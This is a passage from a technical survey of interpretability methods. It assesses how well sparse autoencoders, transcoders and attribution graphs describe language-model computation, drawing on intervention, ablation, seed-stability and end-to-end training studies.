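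A JumpReLU feature with a positive threshold never has a negative activation, so an intervention that makes it negative gives it a value it never takes naturally. The original model may then receive activations unlike any it computes on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives synthetic examples in which such activations switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, while the output still matches the researcher's hypothesis. They can also change behaviour in ways that the test doesn't detect. Some unusual activations are harmless because they differ from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later computation. A test is more convincing if the effect appears at modest strength and grows smoothly, and if equally large changes to unrelated features don't produce it.

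### Tests with openly available models

Several laboratories have built attribution graphs for open models and tested features from them. In their review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end. For example, "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with ", he was arrested" or "was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

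*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarizes a study of whether models plan rhymes, in which Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that both predict the planned word before the model writes it and causally affect that word. A feature could predict the word without the model ever using it, so showing a causal effect requires an intervention.

Mazur and colleagues used stricter controls in their study of image generators. In ten experiments, human raters compared images made with and without an intervention and did not know which was which. The researchers had built about 150 graphs while looking for examples. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked.

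They also compared different ways of choosing features, with the same budget for each intervention. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time. This suggests that the graph contained useful causal information that activity alone didn't provide, but it doesn't show that the graph's edge weights were accurate.

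### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often test whether a component is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. This test can miss mechanisms that work in parallel. Suppose two routes each add 4 to the logit of "Austin", and the closest competitor has a logit of 3. Removing one route leaves "Austin" at 4, still in first place, while removing both leaves it at 0. Neither route seems to matter if we remove them one at a time and check only whether the top token changes, although together they determine the answer. Measuring the logit would reveal a drop of 4 for each.

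For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a path in Gemma 2 2B from Dallas through "Texas" features to "Austin", along with shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin. If the shortcuts are strong enough, the model could still answer correctly without the "Texas" features, but that wouldn't show that the path through Texas was absent from the original computation.

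Features that were inactive on the original prompt may also become active to compensate for an ablation, reducing its effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider necessity too strict a standard for choosing which mechanisms to study. A feature can also be necessary but explain very little. For example, a model might be unable to answer 36+59 without a feature that recognizes arithmetic, but that feature doesn't explain how the model adds.

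A circuit is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the model. To test this, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. The result depends on the ablation method.

### Why circuit scores depend on the ablation method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined this problem in circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Its main example is a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the correct name, "Mary". The standard score is the share of the original model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" that remains when only the circuit is intact.

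The paper that introduced the circuit reported a score of 87%, measured by replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages from prompts containing three different names. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods could give scores above 100% or below 0%.

Cutting individual connections instead of replacing whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only at those the circuit excludes. The number of prompts used to calculate the averages also affected the score.

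The order of averaging also affected the scores. Suppose the original's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the original on average but fail on many individual examples.

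These differences arise partly because the tests measure different things. Replacing an activation with zero removes everything in it, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must supply that information as well as the specific name. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts removes only what varies between them, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

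Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries only information about token positions. Replacing its activation with the one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zero removes information that the program needs. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when activations are swapped between prompts. Three automated search methods found the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same ablation method that the searches used.

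Circuits made of sparse features can also have scores far from 1, the score at which a circuit matches the full model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies circuits that process ambiguous sentences, two circuits in Gemma scored 0.07 and 0.23, while one in Pythia-70M scored 3.48. Including more features brought the scores closer to 1, though not steadily. A score far above 1 suggests that the circuit leaves out components that normally oppose the behaviour.

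A single score also combines properties that researchers can test separately. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. A circuit could pass the first test because it includes most of the model.

Ablating a transcoder feature by setting it to zero is less arbitrary than ablating an attention head, because zero is the feature's normal value on most tokens. But researchers still have to choose which layers to change. The correlation of 0.72 comes from ablating each feature at the layer where it reads and the next two layers, a range that Ameisen and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Another range could give a different correlation for the same graphs.

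## Whether the substitute's features correspond to units of the original

Perturbation tests measure the effect of changing the original model's activations along a feature's direction, but that direction comes from the substitute, and the original may have no unit that corresponds to the feature. To check whether it does, researchers have compared features with the units of a model built to have known units, with the neurons of ordinary models, and with the features of substitutes trained from other random starting points, called seeds.

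Testing on a model with known units can show whether a training method finds the right ones, but ordinary models may have no such units. Neurons are real parts of an ordinary model, so a feature that matches a neuron has a counterpart there. A feature that matches no neuron may still be correct, because the model may represent something with a combination of neurons. Training with several seeds shows which features depend on the random initialization, but two runs can make the same mistake or correctly describe the same thing in different ways.

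### A model with known units

Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina built a language model with known units in *Sparse Transformer*. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional stream, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. Its output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors:

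$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i v_i, \qquad |S(x)| = 8$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of active neurons, and $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and writing direction of neuron $i$. With so few neurons active at once, each one has to specialize. One responds to verbs about planning, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story. In an automated test on 100 neurons, a language model given only a description of each neuron correctly predicted where the neuron would be active 86.6% of the time. The score was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%.

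Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 features. For each true neuron, they found the learned writing direction closest to the neuron's own, then averaged the cosine similarities. They repeated the test with other rules for choosing the active features.

| Rule for active features | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Eight per token, as in the original | 0.709 | 0.465 |
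| Four per token | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Sixteen per token | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Eight on average (BatchTopK) | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Eight, in nested groups (Matryoshka) | 0.559 | 0.365 |

If the learned vectors pointed in random directions, the closest of the 8,192 to a given neuron would have a similarity of about 0.24 in this space. Both methods did much better than that, but neither recovered the neurons exactly. An average of 0.709 could mean that every neuron has a match at 45 degrees, or that 62% have a perfect match and the rest match no better than chance.

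The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with a normalized error of only about 1%, so even very accurate outputs did not guarantee the right units. The SAE's error was just under 4%. Its result is more surprising because each output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, as an SAE assumes, yet the SAE found other vectors that reconstructed the outputs well. A transcoder must also predict from the input which features will be active, which probably rules out some of these alternatives.

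This MLP is an unusually favourable case for transcoders too, because it has the form that a transcoder assumes, so a transcoder with the right weights could copy it perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder still beat the SAE when it chose active features by a different rule from the MLP's. This is good evidence that the transcoder's lead doesn't depend on an exact match of form, but weaker evidence about ordinary MLPs, which may have no sparse units to recover. They also gave both substitutes the correct number of features, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

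### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned away from neurons partly because circuits built from neurons seemed much larger than those built from SAE features, as Marks and colleagues had found for subject–verb agreement.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this gap to the method of earlier comparisons, which treated the dimensions of the MLP's output as the neurons. The MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together in that output, and no single output dimension has a special role. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits needed about a hundredth as many units.

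They closed the rest of the gap by estimating each neuron's importance differently. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two contrasting inputs. They instead took a single gradient through a version of the model with its attention patterns, normalization and nonlinearities frozen, much as in a local replacement model. When they tested the circuits on the original model, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. The model kept its preference for the correct verb when they replaced all other neurons' activations with averages, and lost it when they replaced the circuit's activations instead.

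On subject–verb agreement, circuits built from SAE features on the MLP outputs were about as small as circuits of neurons, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms. The task is simple, and neurons may do worse on others. But a circuit of neurons needs no error terms, and its units certainly exist in the original model.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons can form small circuits, it isn't obvious what transcoders add. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski studied this question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and called such features *neuron features*.

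To compare a feature with a neuron, they needed a reading direction for each neuron. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

For large $g_i$, the nonlinear function $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so $a_i$ is roughly $g_i u_i$. The gradient of $a_i$ is then roughly $u_i w_i^{\text{gate}} + g_i w_i^{\text{up}}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ have similar magnitudes, the gradient points roughly along $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of $u_i$.

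A neuron feature is one whose reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some tests) with those of a single neuron. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, such a match practically never happens by chance. In most of the transcoders, these features also form a separate cluster, so the cutoff isn't entirely arbitrary. Both directions have to match because, when only the writing directions were similar, the neuron's activation poorly predicted when the feature would be active.

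Neuron features are a small part of most transcoders but are active far more often than other features. The table's first two columns of figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and use the 0.6 threshold. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers and uses the 0.7 threshold.

| Original model | Share of features | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter |
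|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

The share of neuron features depends heavily on the layer and threshold chosen. By the looser measure, they account for most activations in nearly all these models, and their share in Gemma grows steadily with model size. By the stricter one, they account for more than half in only seven of the 13 transcoders, and their share no longer grows steadily with size. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 38% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers but at most 33% in the first third, so a circuit's early steps depend mostly on features that match no neuron.

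### Agreement between the Jacobians

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the features respond to small changes as the original MLP does. They computed the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, flattened each matrix into a vector, and took the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Olah had proposed training transcoders to match the original's Jacobian, but Shabalin and Piotrowski measured transcoders trained in the usual way.

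For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per active feature, so the researchers could also calculate it from only some of the features. The similarity was again about 0.3 using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the remaining features.

A transcoder with a few dozen active features cannot score 1, because a sum of 50 such matrices can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, and the residual stream has 2,560. A fairer comparison is with the same number of the MLP's own most active neurons. In the late layers of the larger Gemma models, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

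The measure favours features that copy single neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons and a copy of an active neuron must agree with part of it. A feature that correctly combined ten neurons and left out their interference with other features would agree much less. The low score means the other features explain little of how the layer responds to small changes, but it doesn't show that what they do explain is wrong. A set of features could score 0.05 by reproducing a small part of the Jacobian perfectly. The test covers only small changes at the inputs the model received, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the features respond faithfully to interventions.

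### Pruned neurons as a substitute

The MLP's own neurons can serve as a sparse substitute if one keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token and zeroes the rest. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that thresholded neurons like these did worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this on Gemma 3 4B, where pruned neurons had a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average vector.

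They then passed the pruned output $y$ through a trained linear map at each layer:

$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

With this correction, KL was lower than for transcoders, but FVU was still substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. When they added a second linear path directly from the layer's input, FVU improved but KL didn't. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

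The two results are compatible, because Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons without a correction. But the new comparison isn't quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to lower KL, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the MLP's output. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this training, and transcoders with a similar correction might do as well. The map also changes neuron $i$'s write direction from $w_i$ to $Ww_i$, so the corrected substitute's neurons still read what the original neurons read but don't write exactly the same thing.

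A lower KL also doesn't guarantee better attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those from Gemma Scope 2, a public set of transcoders, though not lower than those from TopK transcoders.

### What neurons miss

Transcoder features are better than neurons at picking out narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security". They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated that unit contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons. The advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one.

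On 113 broader classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, single neurons did at least as well as transcoder features. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret when a language model judged them by their strongest activations, but transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret when the examples covered the whole range of activations. A neuron may have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is less active.

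In a small case study, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", and three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. One of them also responds to "transparent", and another to many colours. Some transcoder features combine two to four such neurons and respond to "red" alone. The connection between combined and separate units is easier to measure in the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, who trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. The activity of each neuron in the sparse MLP was mostly spread over about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mostly reflected about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. If ordinary models store features this way, a correct transcoder feature needn't resemble any single neuron.

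A study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B gives more evidence about features that match neurons only loosely. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in one transcoder that write to the same part of the stream. The writing directions of 63 were close to those of the neurons, and the other 24 were less similar. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard these as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 may carry a parallel part of the signal that matters only when the rest is gone.

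### Features from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features recurred when they retrained an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B using a different random seed. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with the same sparsity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders of different sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose reading and writing directions each had a similarity above 0.7 with its own.

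| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Share of all features | Share of activations | Shared features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. The largest transcoder had about as many shared features as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron once for each sign (20,480). About 90% of neuron features recurred at every size, compared with 9% of the other features in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest.

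The other features may depend on the seed because training hardly moves many of them. Their reading directions had a median similarity of 0.48 with the random directions they started from, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the neurons' reading directions instead, the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's reading direction rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Features can therefore read very different directions and still reconstruct accurately.

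JumpReLU transcoders are an exception to the finding that stable features are mostly neurons. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred with another seed but only 13,000 that matched neurons, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these are. Many public transcoders use JumpReLU, as do the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, so the finding may not apply to them.

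### Stable regions with unstable features

A feature may disappear when the substitute is trained with a new seed, even though the substitute still represents the same part of activation space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar writing direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of them, but most features recurred in nearly all or almost none. The average is probably higher here partly because the SAEs are smaller and the test ignores reading directions.

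Stable features contributed more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable features still increased prediction loss far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

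Taken together, however, one SAE's unstable features covered much the same directions as another's. They occupied a lower-dimensional part of the space than the stable features did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. In these tests, the SAEs found the right region but divided it up differently each time.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can happen. Suppose one SAE has features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has features at 60°, 180° and 300°. With either SAE, any vector in the plane is a sum of at most two features with positive activations. But the closest features in the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, training favors neither set.

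The two SAEs would still produce different graphs. Suppose an activation has length 1 and points along 0°, and a later unit's input is the activation's component in that direction. The first SAE has one active feature, with an edge of 1 to the later unit. The second has two, at 60° and 300°, each with an edge of 0.5, so the total is also 1.

### Graphs from different seeds

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested whether real graphs from different seeds agree once one allows for such combinations. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. The graph here is a matrix of the effect of each layer-3 feature on each layer-4 feature:

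$$W = E\,J\,D$$

The columns of $D$ are the writing directions at layer 3, the rows of $E$ are the reading directions at layer 4, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the original model between them. Suppose that a matrix $M$ builds the writing directions of SAE pair $A$ out of those of pair $B$, and that a matrix $N$ does the same for the reading directions. These two maps then convert one pair's graph into the other's:

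$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M .$$

Li restricted the maps to combinations of a few vectors and scored how well the converted graph matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and an empty graph scores 0. For the whole graph, matching features one to one scored 0.22, while combinations scored 0.57. Most features had no single counterpart, since only 20% of the layer-3 writing directions could be reproduced with a single vector.

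Attribution graphs normally include only active features. When Li considered only the effects among $A$'s active features, the combinations scored 0.85 if they could use all of $B$'s features, but 0.47 if they could use only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features that came closest to being among the $k$ largest recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two graphs can therefore look quite different because their SAEs split the same signal differently and then drop different pieces.

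The cutoff also affects predictions about interventions. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one feature, and the top two scores are 1.00 and 0.99. If an intervention lowers the first score to 0.98, that feature switches off and the other switches on. The activations move from (1, 0) to (0, 0.99), a distance of about 1.4, though the score fell by only 0.02. In public SAEs for Pythia models, Li found that removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases.

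An ordinary attribution graph misses these switches because it keeps the original set of active features. For one pair of SAEs, its median error in predicting the new activations was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then chooses the top $k$ again. This lowered the error to 0.121.

The margin graph predicted the model's output less well than the ordinary graph, though. Li spliced the predicted activations into the model, kept the SAE's original reconstruction error, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When features switch on and off, the reconstruction changes more than the original activation, and a change in the reconstruction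 error cancels the excess. The switches do occur in the SAE, but they don't correspond to equally large changes in the original model. Li tested the output on only one task and one pair of SAEs, and the effect was much weaker in a ReLU SAE, where features don't compete for a fixed number of places.

### False features or several valid descriptions

Shabalin and Piotrowski hold that a feature should count as real only if it recurs across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude more mildly that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of what the model uses. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are parts of different but equally good descriptions of the same region.

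Recurrence across seeds can't by itself settle whether features correspond to units of the original model. In the plane example, no feature recurs, but both descriptions are exact. A false feature could also recur every time if it lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah's datapoint feature, which memorized a repeated input, lowers the penalty whatever the seed, and the same may be true of a CLT feature that skips a step.

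It is easier to accept that several different sets of features can be valid for SAEs than for transcoders, which must also match how the layer computes its output. Two transcoders that describe the same computation with different features must have the same total response to a small change in the input. Freedom in choosing features therefore can't by itself explain the Jacobian score of 0.05 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for all the non-neuron features together. These features may instead leave out interference, account for only a small part of the layer's response, or compute their outputs in the wrong way.

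Interventions on the original model could help to explain why transcoders trained from two random seeds learn different features. If both transcoders correctly predict the effects of the interventions, their features are probably alternative descriptions of one mechanism. If their predictions differ, at least one transcoder misrepresents the computation, even if both reproduce the layer's outputs well.

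## Training the substitute, or the model, to preserve predictions

Ordinary training rewards an SAE or transcoder for copying a vector, whether or not later layers use everything in it. To reduce the harm to predictions from substitution, researchers have trained the substitute on the model's output, adapted the language model to the substitute, and added a linear path to the transcoder. All three methods improve the predictions, but they can do so without making the substitute's computation more like the original's.

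### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that an SAE trained on squared error may describe the structure of the dataset instead of what the network computes with. Their *end-to-end* SAE drops the reconstruction loss. During training, they splice the SAE's output into the frozen language model, run the later layers, and minimize

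$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Here KL measures how much the model's predictions with the SAE differ from those without it, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The loss does not require the SAE's output to resemble the activation it replaces.

The later layers could therefore reach the same prediction by a different route. To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues also trained a version with *downstream reconstruction* terms. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of $L$, and $a_k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ are the activations at a later layer without and with the SAE, the loss becomes

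$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert_2^2 .$$

They compared three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small, chosen because they raised the prediction loss by similar amounts.

| Trained to match | L0 | Features in use | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
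| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by the ordinary SAE. Giving the ordinary SAE more features or training it on twice as much text didn't noticeably help. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

The SAE trained only on the output had much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE. Adding the downstream terms to training reduced these errors to about the ordinary SAE's level. The output-only SAE's features also changed a lot with the random seed, while most features of the other two SAEs recurred across seeds. Braun and colleagues suggest that many sets of features can produce the same output distribution through different paths in the network.

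### How output training can reward an idle route

A small example shows why the loss might favour another path. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, $u$ and $v$, and a later layer computes a logit $w = u + 10v$. In the original model, $v$ is always 0 on the training text, so only $u$ contributes to the logit. When $u$ is 2, the logit is 2.

An SAE can reproduce this logit by writing $(2, 0)$, which copies the activation, or $(0, 0.2)$, which uses the idle route. KL is zero in both cases. Braun and colleagues fix the length of each writing direction at 1, so the copy requires a feature activation of 2 and the idle route requires only 0.2. The sparsity penalty is $2\phi$ for the copy and $0.2\phi$ for the idle route, so training on the output alone favors the idle route.

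The two models then respond differently to interventions. If a researcher blocks the route that reads $u$, the original's logit falls to 0, but the spliced model's stays at 2. A circuit traced through the spliced model would include a connection that the original doesn't use on this text.

The downstream terms penalize this detour. After the later layer, the stream $(u, v, w)$ is $(2, 0, 2)$ in the original model and $(0, 0.2, 2)$ in the spliced model, so the squared difference is 4.04. If this is the only later layer compared, $L-l$ is 2, and the accurate copy has the lower total loss when $\beta$ is more than about $0.89\phi$.

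Small detours are harder to prevent. Suppose the sparsity penalty has shrunk the SAE's output to $(1.5, 0)$. The later stream is then $(1.5, 0, 1.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. If the SAE adds 0.05 along $v$, the stream becomes $(1.5, 0.05, 2)$ and the error falls to about 0.25. The downstream terms reward the idle route because it corrects the logit while adding almost no error of its own. Similar reconstruction errors in later layers are therefore encouraging, but the SAE may still have opened a new route.

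### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

End-to-end training is expensive because each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error first and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this final stage is

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

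Training recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that both terms have the same size. For example, if the squared error is 200 and KL is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 500 and the total is still 200. Keeping the total unchanged preserves its balance with any sparsity penalty from the earlier stage.

The fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the increase in cross-entropy. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features per token and took about half the time. It did worse at 20 active features, where training seemed not to have converged.

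This loss compares the SAE's output with the original activation at the same layer, which Braun and colleagues' losses do not. The large detour in the example would produce a reconstruction error of 4.04 at that layer. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the prediction loss was almost the same but the reconstruction error was much larger. The SAE could move away from the original activations without improving its predictions, so it makes sense to keep the reconstruction term.

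Much of the prediction error seems easy to correct. A low-rank linear map or a small MLP placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the fine-tune's gain, and adding either one after fine-tuning gave very little further improvement. Even a rank-2 change to the SAE's weight matrices captured more than half the gain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that a trained linear correction brought the KL of pruned neurons below that of transcoders. If such small corrections can improve predictions this much, better predictions are weak evidence that the features have become better units of explanation.

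On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on a test of whether single features identify known concepts, but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests than other SAEs with similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that they may represent the model's computation more faithfully, but in features that score as less interpretable on current tests. We can't tell from the scores whether this is true or the features are simply worse.

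In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the writing directions more than the reading directions. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, so a label can remain accurate while the feature's effect on later layers changes. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature activations can stay the same while downstream behaviour changes.

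### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE alone and changed the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a network. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$W_0\,x + A B\,x,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and only they are trainable. A matrix with 2,000 rows and columns has 4 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 64,000. Training minimizes the KL between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE in place.

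With public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. Using their own SAE on the same model, Chen and colleagues reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same loss. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, an end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than their method did. Karvonen later found that fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

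The gains were largest when Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once.

| SAEs inserted | Loss without adaptation (nats) | Loss with adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

Without adaptation, the model with 15 SAEs predicts little better than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 11.8 nats. Adaptation adjusts the language model's own weights to the SAEs' errors, whereas residualized SAEs reduce how much errors accumulate by changing what each SAE learns.

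A researcher who studies the adapted model may not be explaining the original one. Suppose a layer multiplies $u$ by 2, and the SAE outputs only 80% of $u$. An adapter can restore the correct result by raising the factor to 2.5. The new factor is wrong for the original model, but a researcher who knew about the shrinkage could correct for it. The problem is worse if the SAE loses the information that a noun is plural. The adapter might learn to infer this from the feature for "teachers", a connection the original model never had. A circuit in the adapted model would include this connection, and the improved predictions would make the circuit look more credible.

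Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that inserting an SAE already changes the computation and that adaptation brings the combined system closer to the original. On 500,000 tokens, adaptation also made the activations after the SAE slightly more similar to the original model's, so there was no sign that the adapted model reaches its predictions in a very different way.

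That is good evidence that the adapted combination matches the original model more closely than the unadapted one does. But the activations moved only slightly while the loss gap shrank by a third or more, so the later layers may mostly have become less sensitive to the SAE's errors. Adapting only the next layer gave 88% of the gain from adapting every layer after the SAE. The loss got worse on 37% of tokens, but the match to the original isn't necessarily worse there, since the original may also have predicted those tokens badly.

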